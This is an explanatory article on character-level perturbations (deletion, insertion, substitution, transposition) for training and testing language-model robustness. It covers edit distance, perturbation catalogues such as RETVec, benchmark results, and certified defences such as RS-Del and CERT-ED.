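# Character-level text perturbations for making language models robust: deletion, insertion, substitution and transposition

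## Why developers misspell text on purpose

A character-level perturbation is a small change that a developer makes on purpose to the letters of a text, and that should leave the meaning intact. Researchers usually sort these changes into four families. Each family contains the perturbations that use the same edit operation, which is one change to a string of characters: deleting a character, inserting one, substituting one for another, or transposing two. A line from a hotel review, "The service was friendly and quick", looks like this after one edit of each kind:

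- Deletion: The service was *frendly* and quick.
- Insertion: The service was *friendlly* and quick.
- Substitution: The service was *friemdly* and quick.
- Transposition: The service was *freindly* and quick.

The transposed version exchanges two adjacent letters. That is a neighbour swap, the simplest transposition.

Most readers will still take the misspelt sentence as praise, and a developer wants a language model to do the same. The developer can add the sentence to the model's training examples, still labelled as a positive review, so that the model learns to give both spellings the same answer. Alternatively, the developer can keep it out of training and use it to test whether the model still classes the review as positive. The original sentence, before any perturbation, is called the clean text.

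People often misspell words, but edited prose contains few errors, so developers add them to training text. Kukich's 1992 survey of three decades of research on spelling correction, *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, cites a count of about 500 typos per million words in Associated Press news wire, or 0.05%. In typed telephone conversations by deaf users, two studies found misspellings in 5% and 6% of words. A model trained on news wire and then used by people who type like that will receive errors about a hundred times as often as it did in training.

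Researchers distinguish natural noise, which consists of errors collected from people's writing, from synthetic noise, which consists of errors generated by a program. Synthetic noise costs almost nothing to produce and always comes with the clean original text. Someone who collects natural noise has to work out what each writer meant, which is not always possible. For example, *acress*, one of Kukich's examples, could be a misspelling of *actress*, *acres* or *access*.

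### Where the four operations come from

The list of four error types is much older than language models, and a little older than the study usually credited with it. *A Method for Analyzing Typewriting and Typesetting Errors* (1961) gives the common typographical errors as an omitted letter, an extra letter, an incorrect letter and transposed letters. Its purpose was quality control. Typing errors often follow a Poisson distribution, as rare and independent events do, so a manager could apply the statistics of factory inspection to typists and proofreaders.

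*A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (Damerau, 1964) used the same list to correct words. The program looks up each word in a dictionary. If the word is missing, the program assumes that it contains at most one error, which may be a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter or a single transposition. It then checks each dictionary entry to see whether one such error would explain the difference. For example, it would match *freindly* to *friendly*, which differs by one transposition. In a test on garbled text, the method correctly identified over 95% of errors of these types.

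The assumption of a single error was based on Damerau's study of spelling errors in an information-retrieval system. Kukich reports that Damerau found a single instance of one of the four errors in approximately 80% of all misspelt words. The 95% is a separate measure of how well a program handled the kinds of error it was built for.

The share of misspellings that are a single edit from the correct word varies between collections of text. Kukich cites a study of 50,000 errors in scientific databases in which only 6% of the misspellings contained more than one error, and a study of handwritten school essays in which 31% did. Mitton, who carried out the essay study, puts the single-edit share at 80% to 95% in large files of mainly typing errors (*Spellchecking by computer*, 1996). He explains the gap by saying that people who do not know how to spell a word stray further from it than people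 who mistype it. *Disapont*, for instance, is two letters short of *disappoint*.

Damerau's figures also came only from English, although researchers later applied them to Basque, Persian and Arabic. *Spelling Error Patterns in Brazilian Portuguese* (Gimenes, Roman and Carvalho, 2015) checked them against two collections of typed Portuguese. Over 85% of the misspelt words again contained just one error, but about half of all errors involved an accent or a cedilla, such as *Pao* for *Pão* (bread). Roughly nine in ten of the single errors fit Damerau's four types if a wrong or missing accent counts as a substitution. Otherwise, the list omits the most common mistake in the language. One edit per word is therefore a reasonable default for imitating typing slips in English, but a weaker one for poor spellers and for languages with many accents. The 80% figure also does not imply that the four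 operations are equally common.

Separate work on error-correcting codes produced a similar list at almost the same time. These codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can reconstruct it after the channel has damaged it. *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals* (Levenshtein, 1965) deals with messages made of zeros and ones, in which the channel may drop, add or flip a digit. A "reversal" here is the flipping of a digit, 0 into 1 or 1 into 0, which is a substitution in a two-symbol alphabet, not two digits changing places. Levenshtein's list therefore lacks the fourth operation in Damerau's, transposition. The two standard versions of edit distance, the smallest number of edit operations that turns one string into another, still differ in whether they include it.

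Both lines of work try to correct errors. A program can also generate errors by applying the same operations to correct text, and spelling researchers began doing this well before anyone needed to test language models. According to Kukich, Grudin analysed the mistakes of six expert and eight novice typists and then, in 1981, built a computer model of typing that produced the same sorts of errors. Kernighan and colleagues later searched 44 million words of news wire and found over 25,000 misspellings that a single edit could turn into exactly one dictionary word. They used these to compile a frequency table for each of the four operations. Writers had written *a* instead of *e* 238 times, for example, and had dropped a *t* after an *i* 231 times. The tables were made for a spelling corrector, but a developer can also use them to generate errors, instead of giving every letter the same chance.

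### How a model receives a word

A language model computes with numbers, so a tokeniser first cuts the text into units called tokens and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. For each number, the model stores a vector, which is a list of values it learned in training. The model computes with these vectors rather than with the letters, so the effect of a misspelling on the input depends on the size of the tokens.

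| Unit | Clean word: *friendly* | Misspelling: *freindly* |
|---|---|---|
| Whole word | the entry for *friendly* | the entry for "unknown word" |
| Subword token | friendly | fre + ind + ly |
| Character | f r i e n d l y | f r e i n d l y |
| Byte | 102 114 105 101 110 100 108 121 | 102 114 101 105 110 100 108 121 |

(The subword split is an illustration. Each tokeniser makes its own.)

**Whole words.** Many older models use a word list, much as a spelling checker does. The Unix program *spell*, which Kukich describes, looked up every string in a dictionary of 25,000 words and returned the ones it could not find. A model with a word list usually replaces each missing word with a single entry shared by all unknown strings. *Frendly*, *friendlly*, *friemdly* and *freindly* then become the same input, as does any string of random letters, and the model can only use the rest of the sentence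 to interpret the word.

A different problem arises when an edit produces another real word, as when *from* becomes *form*. The lookup succeeds, and the model receives the wrong word with no sign of an error. Kukich and Mitton both cite a 1986 study by Peterson on how often typing slips do this, but Kukich gives the share as at least 16% and Mitton as possibly as high as 16%. The risk is mostly in short words. As Mitton points out, a slip in *sat* easily gives *set*, *sit* or *sad*, while a slip in *antirrhinum* almost never gives a word. Such edits also don't fit neatly under the definition of a perturbation, because the meaning may have changed. A reader can correct "The cat sad" to "The cat sat", but a reader who sees "The patent is ready" has no reason to suspect that the original word was *patient*.

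Most current language models use **subword tokens**, which are frequent pieces of text, often whole common words, that the tokeniser treats as single units. The developer builds the vocabulary by running an algorithm over a large body of text to find these pieces. A common word such as *friendly* often gets its own entry. The tokeniser assembles a rare string from shorter pieces, down to single characters or bytes if necessary, and this fallback lets it represent any string. However, the number for *friendly* is unrelated to the numbers for *fre*, *ind* and *ly*, so swapping two letters to make *freindly* can replace the model's whole input for that word.

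**Characters and bytes.** Some models take single characters as their units, and others take bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. In both cases, a misspelled word stays close to the original. Swapping two neighbouring letters in *friendly* changes two of its eight positions. A deletion removes one unit and moves the later ones up by one place, while an insertion adds one and moves the later ones back by one place. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and a letter such as *ã* takes two, so losing an accent changes the length of a byte sequence but not of a character sequence. The drawback of small units is that the model has to do more computation for the same text, because *friendly* takes up eight places where a subword tokeniser might need one.

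### Three uses of the same edits

In noise-augmented training, a program makes perturbed copies of training examples and keeps their original labels. The model then trains on the copies, usually together with the clean examples. The label for the hotel review is "positive". For a translation system, the correct translation serves as the label and is left unperturbed, so the system learns to turn misspelt English into correctly spelt German. The method depends on the label still being right after the edit. If the program changes *not* to *now* in a review, for example, the copy has a false label.

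A robustness test measures a model without changing it. The developer runs the model on examples it did not see in training, once as clean text and once with random edits, and compares the two scores. Because the examples are otherwise identical, the edits account for the difference. The result is an average, so it estimates how the model handles typical errors from the program that generated them.

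An adversarial edit is one that somebody chose because it makes a particular model fail. To find one, a searcher tries an edit, looks at the model's output, and keeps the edit if it pushes the output towards a wrong answer. A random test may use exactly the same edits, but it picks them by chance.

A random test and an exhaustive search can give very different results because even one word has many possible misspellings. A word of *n* different letters has *n* possible deletions, 25*n* substitutions by another lower-case letter and *n* − 1 swaps of neighbouring letters. Insertions yield 25*n* + 26 different strings, since doubling a letter gives the same result whether the copy goes before or after it. The total is 52*n* + 25, so *friendly* has 441 misspellings at a distance of one edit. Suppose that a model calls the review negative for 4 of them. A test that draws one of the 441 at random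 will record a failure less than 1% of the time, while a search that tries them all will always find one. The random test better reflects what happens when ordinary users mistype, while the search is more useful when somebody has a reason to get a message past the model, as a spammer does with a filter. A developer can also train the model on the misspellings that a search finds.

### Scores and rates

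Research in this field often measures performance by accuracy or BLEU. Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model gets right. BLEU scores a machine translation, usually from 0 to 100, by how many of its one- to four-word sequences also occur in a human translation, with a penalty if it is too short.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on clean text, and robustness is how much of its clean performance a model keeps on perturbed text. A more robust model can still be less accurate. Suppose perturbation lowers model A's accuracy from 95% to 76% and model B's from 80% to 72%. Model B is more robust because it keeps nine tenths of its clean accuracy while model A keeps eight tenths, but model A still gets more answers right on the perturbed text. A robustness figure is therefore hard to use without the clean accuracy.

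The perturbation rate is the share of characters, or of words, that the developer changes, so it needs a unit. "The service was friendly and quick" has six words and 29 letters, so one deleted letter is a rate of 17% by words and 3.4% by letters. Kukich calculates that, for scanners that turn printed pages into text, one wrong character in 100 amounts to roughly one wrong word in 20 if words average five characters. At higher rates, the word rate is no longer proportional to the character rate, because several edits may land in the same word. If a program changes each letter independently with a probability of 10%, a five-letter word stays intact with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. The program therefore damages about 41% of five-letter words and 57% of eight-letter words.

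## What separates the four families, and where they overlap

Each edit operation has an exact definition on a string of *n* characters:

- Deletion removes the character at one position and closes the gap, so *letter* becomes *lettr*.
- Insertion adds a character before, between or after the existing ones, so *letter* becomes *lettver*.
- Substitution replaces the character at one position with a different character, so *letter* becomes *lettar*.
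- Transposition changes the order of the characters without adding or removing any. A neighbour swap exchanges two adjacent characters that differ, so *letter* becomes *lettre*.

| Operation | Length | Letters and their counts | Order of the original letters that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | *n* − 1 | one lost | kept |
| Insertion | *n* + 1 | one gained | kept |
| Substitution | *n* | one lost, one gained | kept |
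| Neighbour swap | *n* | unchanged | one adjacent pair reversed |

A deletion removes information, so it tests whether a model can recover a word from the remaining letters. Even a reader who knows where the gap is has 26 letters to choose from. An insertion keeps every original letter, so it tests whether the model can ignore the extra one. A reader who finds the extra letter can restore the word by removing it. A swap of two neighbouring letters is just as easy to undo for a reader who knows where it happened.

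Substitution removes a correct letter and adds a wrong one, which makes failures harder to interpret. Suppose a model misclassifies a review because of *friemdly*. Either the missing *n* or the added *m* may have caused the error. A developer can test *friedly*, which only lacks the *n*, and *friemndly*, which only has the extra *m*. If the model fails on *friedly* but not on *friemndly*, the missing letter is the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike substitution, deletion and insertion also shift all the later letters by one place.

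Transposition is the only family that keeps the same letters and changes just their order. *The stringdist Package for Approximate String Matching* (van der Loo, 2014) describes a distance based only on letter counts, so *ab* and *ba* are at distance zero. A model that compared strings this way would pass every transposition test but could still fail on the other three families. A good score on transpositions may therefore mean that the model makes little use of letter order, which is a weakness when it has to distinguish *from* and *form*.

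### Counting the edits between two strings

To find the edit distance between two strings, a program compares their beginnings and works towards the ends. Let D(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of the string *s* and the first *j* characters of the string *t*. Building *j* characters from nothing takes *j* insertions, so D(0, *j*) = *j*, and likewise D(*i*, 0) = *i*. Every other D(*i*, *j*) is the smallest of these values:

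- D(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, where the 1 pays for deleting the last character of *s*;
- D(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, where the 1 pays for inserting the last character of *t*;
- D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1), plus 1 for a substitution if the two last characters differ.

"Last" here means last in the part under comparison. These three options define the Levenshtein distance. To include transposition, the program considers one more option whenever the last two characters of *s* are the last two of *t* in reverse order:

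- D(*i* − 2, *j* − 2) + 1, where the 1 pays for a neighbour swap.

The table below works this out for turning *noise* into *nosie*. Two cells change when the program allows transposition, and the arrows show how.

| | (empty) | n | o | s | i | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| n | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| i | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
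| s | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 |
| e | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 → 1 |

The first cell that changes is the one for *nois* and *nosi*. Without transposition, the shortest route takes 2 edits. With it, the program takes the 0 from the cell for *no* and *no* and adds 1 for the swap. The final *e* matches and adds nothing, so the distance between the full words is 2 without transposition and 1 with it.

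Without transposition, a program can turn *noise* into *nosie* by three equally short routes. It can substitute both letters, delete the *i* and put it back after the *s*, or insert an *s* before the *i* and delete the old one. *A Character-level Error Analysis Technique for Evaluating Text Entry Methods* (MacKenzie and Soukoreff, 2002) sorts the errors people make when copying a text into insertions, substitutions and deletions, and weights the counts over all the shortest alignments of the two texts. If the three routes get equal weight, one swap of neighbouring letters counts as two thirds of a substitution, two thirds of a deletion and two thirds of an insertion.

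The distance with transposition also has two versions. The one above is the restricted version, because it never edits the same part of a string twice. Zhao and Sahni (2019), in *String correction using the Damerau-Levenshtein distance*, illustrate the difference with *CA* and *ABC*. The full version takes two edits, swapping the letters of *CA* to get *AC* and then inserting *B* between them. The restricted version can't insert a letter inside a pair it has already swapped, so it needs at least three edits (*CA*, *A*, *AB*, *ABC*).

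To compute the full version, a program replaces the swap option with a more general one. Let *k* be the last position before *i* at which *s* has the character *t<sub>j</sub>*, and let *l* be the last position before *j* at which *t* has the character *s<sub>i</sub>*. The option is then

D(*k* − 1, *l* − 1) + (*i* − *k* − 1) + 1 + (*j* − *l* − 1).

The first bracket counts the letters deleted from between the two letters in *s*, the 1 counts the swap, and the second bracket counts the letters inserted between them in *t*. For *CA* and *ABC*, *i* = 2, *j* = 3 and *k* = *l* = 1, so the total is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

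The restricted version isn't a true distance, because it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. It puts *CA* one edit from *AC*, and *AC* one edit from *ABC*, but *CA* three edits from *ABC*. A developer who makes two edits and then measures the result may get a distance of three. Van der Loo notes that people on the web often mistake the restricted version for the full one, and the restricted version is the default in his own software. The two versions agree on a single edit, so the confusion only matters when a program makes several edits close together.

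### How many misspellings each family contains

The families differ greatly in size. The formula behind the 441 misspellings of *friendly* needs an adjustment for words with double letters, such as *letter*. The number of distinct deletions equals the number of runs, or unbroken stretches of the same character. *Letter* has six letters but five runs (*l*, *e*, *tt*, *e*, *r*), so it has five distinct deletions; removing either *t* gives *leter*. *On the Fixed-Length-Burst Levenshtein Ball with Unit Radius* (2025) gives general formulas for deletions and insertions, which reduce to the ones in the table below for single characters. Unlike the number of deletions, the number of insertions is the same for all strings of a given length, as *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (2022) notes, citing Levenshtein.

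With *r* for the number of runs and an alphabet of *q* = 26 letters, the counts for *letter* are:

| Family | Distinct results of one edit | *letter* | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | *r* | 5 | 1.5% |
| Insertion | 1 + (*n* + 1)(*q* − 1) | 176 | 52.5% |
| Substitution | *n*(*q* − 1) | 150 | 44.8% |
| Neighbour swap | *r* − 1 | 4 | 1.2% |
| All | 2*r* + (2*n* + 1)(*q* − 1) | 335 | 100% |

A developer who wants random misspellings therefore has to decide whether to draw the edit or the family first. Suppose a program makes 1,000 copies of *letter* with one edit in each. If it draws the edit first, with all 335 possible results equally likely, it will produce about 525 insertions and 448 substitutions, but only 15 deletions and 12 swaps. If it draws the family first, it will produce about 250 of each, and the swap *lettre* will appear about 60 times while the insertion *lettver* appears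 once or twice.

Drawing the edit first produces a training set with almost no transpositions, and a test whose average score barely reflects performance on them. Longer words don't help, because with a 26-letter alphabet, deletions and transpositions together always make up less than 4% of the results. A larger alphabet worsens the imbalance. With the 95 printable characters of ASCII, the basic character set for English, deletions and transpositions make up only 0.7% of the results for *letter*. Drawing the family first avoids this, but the model sees the same few deletions and transpositions repeatedly and may learn those strings rather than the general skill. In a test, the developer can report a separate score for each family, which makes the proportions less important.

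Many simple programs draw a position and a letter without checking for duplicates. Norvig (2007), in *Spelling Corrector in Python 3*, generates the four families separately and then removes the duplicates. The accompanying essay, *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, gives the number of raw edits for a word of *n* letters as 54*n* + 25, which is 349 for *letter*. Seven of these change nothing: six replace a letter with itself, and one swaps the two *t*s. A program that draws from the raw list will therefore leave the word intact 2% of the time, so its actual perturbation rate is slightly lower than the developer set.

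The small size of the transposition family also depends on allowing only swaps of neighbouring letters. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, 2017) also uses scrambles that keep only the first and last letters in place, which gives up to (*n* − 2)! orders for a word of *n* letters. For *friendly*, that is 720 orders, compared with 200 single-letter substitutions.

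### Borderline cases

The four families cannot overlap when a word has only one edit. A deletion shortens the word and an insertion lengthens it. A substitution and a neighbour swap both keep the length, but a substitution changes one position and a swap changes two. Comparing the misspelling with the clean word therefore always identifies the family.

Without the clean word, this is impossible: *acress* could come from any of the four families, including a neighbour swap in *caress*.

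When a word has been edited more than once, even comparing it with the clean word may not show which families the edits came from. A program that deletes the *n* from *friendly* and then inserts an *m* in the same place has made two edits from two families, but the result is the same *friemdly* that a single substitution produces. Deletion and insertion alone can turn any string into any other. Some edit distances allow only these two operations, so a substitution counts as two edits. Van der Loo gives the example of *leela* and *leia*, which are three edits apart on this measure and two apart if substitution is allowed. Substitution and transposition are still useful as separate operations because each can correspond to a single typing slip.

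Repeated swaps cause a similar problem. Heigold and colleagues go through a word from left to right and swap neighbouring letters with a fixed probability at each position, so one letter can move several places. If the first two swaps in *letter* both happen, the result is *etlter*. No single neighbour swap turns *letter* into *etlter*, even though the program made only neighbour swaps.

Within a family, the perturbed word often doesn't show which variant produced it. Repeating a letter and inserting a random one can both produce *lettter*, for example. Of the 182 possible single-letter insertions into *letter*, 11 (6%) repeat a neighbouring letter. Similarly, a random substitution sometimes picks a key next to the right one and looks like a keyboard slip.

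Some edits formally fit a family but are hardly typing errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) includes a change from *octopus* to *OCTOPUS*. Computers store capitals under separate codes, so this counts as seven substitutions, the largest possible edit distance between two seven-letter strings, even though a reader sees the same word. A homoglyph, such as a Cyrillic *а* in place of the Latin one, is a single substitution that a reader may not notice. Someone typing English on an English keyboard is unlikely to make this substitution by accident, and it is more likely to be a deliberate attempt to get past a filter.

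The family an accent error belongs to can depend on how the text is encoded. Van der Loo explains that *ö* may be one character or an *o* followed by a mark for the two dots. Losing the dots is a substitution in the first encoding and a deletion in the second. For a language with as many accent errors as Portuguese, the encoding could move a large share of all errors from one family to another. Developers can avoid this inconsistency by converting all text to one encoding before they compare strings.

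When a word has only one edit and the clean word is known, the four families classify the result of that edit. The variants within them, such as keyboard slips and repeated letters, classify ways of producing the result. When a program makes several edits to a word, the family labels only record what the program did, so a developer who wants to analyse errors by family later has to save the labels along with the text.

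### The 22 perturbations of RETVec

The most detailed catalogue built on the four families comes from Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*. RETVec is a system from Google that turns words into vectors, and its developers trained it on misspelt words so that a word and its misspellings would receive similar vectors. They list 22 perturbations:

| Family | Number | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|
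| Deletion | 1 | deletion of a character |
| Insertion | 11 | repeated character; random ASCII character; random letter of the language's alphabet; random Unicode character; random punctuation; punctuation before the word; punctuation after it; emoji before the word; emoji after it; n-gram-based prefix; n-gram-based suffix |
| Substitution | 8 | change of case; neighbouring key on a QWERTY keyboard; homoglyph; random ASCII character; random letter of the language's alphabet; random Unicode character; random punctuation; n-gram-based substitution |
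| Transposition | 2 | neighbour swap; random shuffle of a block of three characters |

(Unicode is the standard that assigns codes to the characters of nearly all scripts; the catalogue draws from its main range of about 65,000. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive characters, here three, four or five.)

The numbers are uneven because an insertion or a substitution needs a new character, while a deletion needs only a position. Of the 22 entries, 19 are mostly different ways of choosing that character. The catalogue could have split deletion as well, for instance into dropped vowels, dropped final letters and double letters reduced to one.

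Several placements are debatable. Adding a comma or an emoji after a word counts as an insertion, but *letter,* with a comma is correct English. These entries are useful for testing whether a system can find a word with something attached to it, but they have little to do with misspelling. Neither does a change of case, since any word can start a sentence. The n-gram entries are named but not defined. The program makes three to five insertions in one step if it adds a whole n-gram to the front of a word, but it may make only one if it uses n-grams to choose a likely letter.

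The entries also overlap. A random ASCII character may be a letter or a punctuation mark, and random punctuation may land at the end of the word, where it duplicates another entry. Three different letters can be reordered in five ways, two of which are neighbour swaps. The overlap does no harm in training, but it makes the count of 22 a poor measure of variety.

A program can also draw a perturbation directly from a catalogue like this, without choosing a family first. If all 22 were equally likely, 50% of the edits would be insertions, 36% substitutions, 9% transpositions and under 5% deletions. Bursztein and colleagues write that each step applies a perturbation from one of the four categories, which suggests that they draw the family first, but they do not give the odds. They also change the grouping within their work, classing keyboard slips as substitutions in the catalogue but listing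 keyboard typos separately from substitution when they test the finished system.

### Other ways to sort the same edits

Heigold and colleagues use a simpler division. They separate "flips", which replace characters with random ones but keep the order, from swaps and scrambles, which change the order but add nothing random. This division fits the table at the start of the section, and it proved useful in their experiments, where a model trained on swaps coped better with scrambles but slightly worse with flips. Deletion belongs on neither side, because it keeps the order and adds nothing. Heigold and colleagues mention removing and adding characters only as other simple perturbations.

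Ma, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models*, define three operations and treat deletion and insertion as forms of the third, replacement. A deletion replaces a character with an empty one, and an insertion replaces a character with itself plus another. The developer then specifies only how likely each position is to change, what share of the characters to change, and which candidates may replace each character. Keyboard typos and accented lookalikes differ only in their lists of candidates. The scheme does not cover transposition, because a swap has to change two positions together and the scheme changes each one separately. Ma and colleagues leave transposition as a more complex operation that needs further definition.

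Other schemes sort partly by where an error comes from or why people can still read it. Moradi and Samwald use seven character-level types. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, present a benchmark called Zéroe, for which they looked for changes that people can read through. Their abstract announces nine modes of attack, but their catalogue lists ten, and they acknowledge that some overlap. Most of the types fit into the four families:

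| Family | Moradi and Samwald | Eger and Benz |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | deletion | removing all vowels; cutting off the last letter; joining words by removing the space |
| Insertion | insertion; repetition | inserting symbols or spaces |
| Substitution | replacement by a neighbouring key; change of case | keyboard typos; visually similar characters |
| Transposition | swapping neighbours | shuffling the inner letters; shuffling all letters |
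| No fixed family | common misspellings | natural errors; phonetic respelling |

The types in the last row fit the four families worst. Moradi and Samwald define one type by its source, a Wikipedia list of common misspellings. Their example, *florescent* for *fluorescent*, is a deletion, but another word on the list may need a substitution or several edits. Phonetic respellings in Zéroe keep roughly the same sound but may change any number of letters. *Attaks* is one deletion away from *attacks*, while *Advorcariel* for *Adversarial* takes several edits. You can't tell from the edit operations alone why these misspellings are readable.

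The same name can also cover different edits. "Insertion" includes emoji in RETVec's catalogue, but Moradi and Samwald's insertion type adds a single character inside a word and treats repeated letters as a separate type. Their "replacement" always uses a neighbouring key, whereas Heigold and colleagues draw from the whole character set and turn *card* into *car¿*. Scores for the same family therefore can't be compared across two papers without checking how each program chooses its characters.

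Moradi and Samwald's results suggest that the source of an error can matter more than the operation. They tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on sorting questions by topic. It scored 90.4 on clean text and between 76.1 and 78.8 on six of the seven types of perturbation. Those six included insertion, deletion, replacement and swapping, whose scores differed by less than two points. On the seventh type, common misspellings, which can involve any of the four operations, the score fell to 58.4. The comparison is not quite fair, because this type replaces any word that appears on a list of common misspellings, while the others edit randomly selected words, so it may have changed more words, or more important ones.

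## Deletion: can the model recover what is missing?

Moradi and Samwald use a typical procedure for random deletion. Their program picks a word at random, checks that it has at least three characters, and removes one character other than the first or last. One of their test questions becomes "Mercury, what year was it discovred?"

These safeguards keep the text readable, but they also narrow the test. In "The service was friendly and quick", 12 of the 29 letters begin or end a word, so the program can never remove them. A three-letter word has only one removable letter, so deletion always turns *was* into *ws*. Because the program picks the word before the letter, it is six times as likely to delete the *a* in *was* as the *n* in *friendly*.

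The minimum word length is unnecessary if the program deletes only inner letters, since a two-letter word has none. A program that can also delete first or last letters needs the minimum, or it will turn *no* into *o*. Either way, the test does not measure how the model handles deletions in very short words, some of which decide the label.

Keeping a word's first and last letters mainly rules out deletions that produce another word. *Rooms* can't become *room*, *they* can't become *the*, and *your* can't become *our*. Deleting an interior letter can still produce another word, as when *three* becomes *tree* or *friend* becomes *fiend*.

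### Which letters go missing

Dropping one letter of a doubled pair, as in *leter*, is the mildest form of deletion. The word keeps all its distinct letters and usually sounds the same, so the model only has to double the *t*. A random deletion may be just as mild or much worse. The *u* in *quick* is easy to restore because English nearly always puts a *u* after a *q*, but *ast* alone could come from *fast*, *last* or *past*.

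Removing all the vowels gives "Th srvc ws frndly nd qck". Ten of the 29 letters are gone and every word is affected, but most readers will still understand it. Short words are harder to recover. "Th bd ws bd" probably means "The bed was bad", but *bd* could also be *bid* or *bud*.

Deleting the last letter of a word tests how a model handles missing grammatical information, because English marks plurals and past tenses at the end of the word. A model that labels reviews as positive or negative can ignore the difference between *rooms* and *room*, but a translation system will translate the plural as a singular.

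Eger and Benz include both variants in their benchmark, so they evidently expected people to read easily without these letters. But including them is weaker evidence than a count of how often readers restore each letter.

Deleting a space affects two words without removing any letters. When *friendly and* becomes *friendlyand*, a model with a word list can't match either word. The result may also be a real word, as when "She was not able" becomes "She was notable", which sounds like praise. A procedure that deletes a letter inside a word, like Moradi and Samwald's, never makes this edit.

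### When context can settle the reading

When several clean words leave the same string behind, as with *ast*, the model has to use the rest of the sentence.

A model needs context to correct *leter*, because the input doesn't show whether the error was a deletion. *Letter* is the only common word that becomes *leter* by losing a letter, but *later*, *lever*, *meter* and *deter* are each one substitution away. The intended word is almost certainly *letter* in "I posted the leter" and probably *later* in "See you leter".

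Deleting the last letter of *planet* leaves *plane*, which is also a valid word. Suppose that someone who means *planet* types *plane* once in 1,000 times. A reader should then correct *plane* to *planet* only if the context makes *planet* more than 1,000 times as likely. "The telescope found a plane orbiting a distant star" probably meets that standard. "We watched the plane from the garden" does not, so it is reasonable for a model to read it as a sentence about aircraft, even if the writer meant *planet*. Whether this matters depends on the task, since the deletion can make a topic label wrong but does not change a sentiment label.

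Most of the damage from deletion seems to come from the word no longer matching the form the model learned, rather than from lost information. Insertion also breaks this match, but it loses no information. Moradi and Samwald compared the two edits on four models from 2018 and 2019 and five tasks. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task, the score was 89.6 on clean text, 79.3 after insertions and 77.7 after deletions. Deletion was worse than insertion in 18 of the 20 combinations, but usually by a small margin.

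One exception is the task of finding names of people, places and organisations, where all four models scored lower on deletions than on insertions, keyboard substitutions or swaps. This may be because context rarely determines a surname. RETVec is another exception, as it has more trouble with deletions than with other typos.

### Deletion as a defence

Random deletion can also protect a model. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of an input and deletes most of the bytes, characters or words in each at random. An ordinary classifier, trained on inputs shortened in this way, labels each copy, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

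The vote comes with a certified radius, which is a number of edits that provably can't change the winning label, even if an attacker chooses them. The radius covers insertions and substitutions as well, even though the defence only deletes. To see why, suppose the whole input is *friendly*, the program deletes each letter with a probability of 90%, and an attacker changes the input to *friemdly*.

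1. Deleting the *n* from *friendly* and the *m* from *friemdly* gives *friedly* in both cases. This is their longest common subsequence, the longest string that deletion alone can produce from both.
2. From there, further deletions produce the same strings with the same probabilities.
3. The *n* is missing from 90% of the copies of *friendly*, and the *m* from 90% of the copies of *friemdly*. These two groups of copies have the same distribution, so they receive the same votes.
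4. The votes can differ only in the remaining 10%. If 95% of the copies of *friendly* vote "positive", then at least 85% of the copies of *friemdly* do too.

In general, let *p* be the deletion probability and μ the winning label's share of the vote. After *r* substitutions, a copy is safe if all *r* changed units are gone, which happens with probability *p<sup>r</sup>*. The label therefore keeps a share of at least

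μ − 1 + *p<sup>r</sup>*.

With two possible labels, the majority label stays the same as long as this share exceeds one half. For *p* = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the share is at least 54% after five substitutions but could fall to 48% after six, so the certified radius is 5.

Insertions and deletions do less harm than substitutions. In *friendlly*, 90% of the copies lose the extra *l*, and those copies have the same distribution as the copies of *friendly*. "Positive" therefore keeps at least 90% of 95%, or 85.5%. The copies of *frendly* match the 90% of copies of *friendly* that lost their *i*. Even if those included all of the 5% classified as "negative", "positive" would still have 85 out of 90, or 94.4%. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) prove that the worst case for any given number of edits consists entirely of substitutions, a result that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*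 (2026) restates. A radius calculated for substitutions is therefore also valid for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

The argument also applies to swapping two adjacent letters. *Friendly* and *freindly* both become *frendly* when they lose their *i*, so a swap can do no more harm than one substitution. However, the published radii are stated in Levenshtein distance, which counts a swap as two edits.

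An input of *n* units has 2*<sup>n</sup>* possible sets of deletions, far too many to check, so the program samples them and uses a conservative estimate of the vote share. In CERT-ED, it draws 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the radius, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

### How large the guarantees are

Under this formula, even a unanimous vote can't give a radius above log ½ / log *p*, which allows 6 edits at a deletion rate of 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. The program must delete almost everything to get a large radius, so the method works best on long inputs with repeated evidence.

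Huang and colleagues built RS-Del to detect malicious software from a program's raw bytes. On one collection of Windows files, with 99.5% of the bytes deleted, it classified 96.5% correctly, compared with 98.9% for the undefended model. The median radius was 137 bytes, one below the maximum. RS-Del could guarantee a correct answer at a distance of 128 bytes for 91% of the files, using about 1,000 runs of the model per file. Trying every possible edit would take more than 10<sup>308</sup> runs. On a second collection, deleting 99% of the bytes gave a median radius of 68 bytes and reduced accuracy more sharply, from 98.9% to 86.9%.

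CERT-ED applies the method to text and extends it to more than two labels. Its experiments delete whole words and measure the radius in words, so any misspelling within a word counts as one substitution, no matter how many characters it changes. Deleting a space counts as two edits, because it changes one word and removes another. The table gives the results with RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, as the base model and a deletion rate of 90%.

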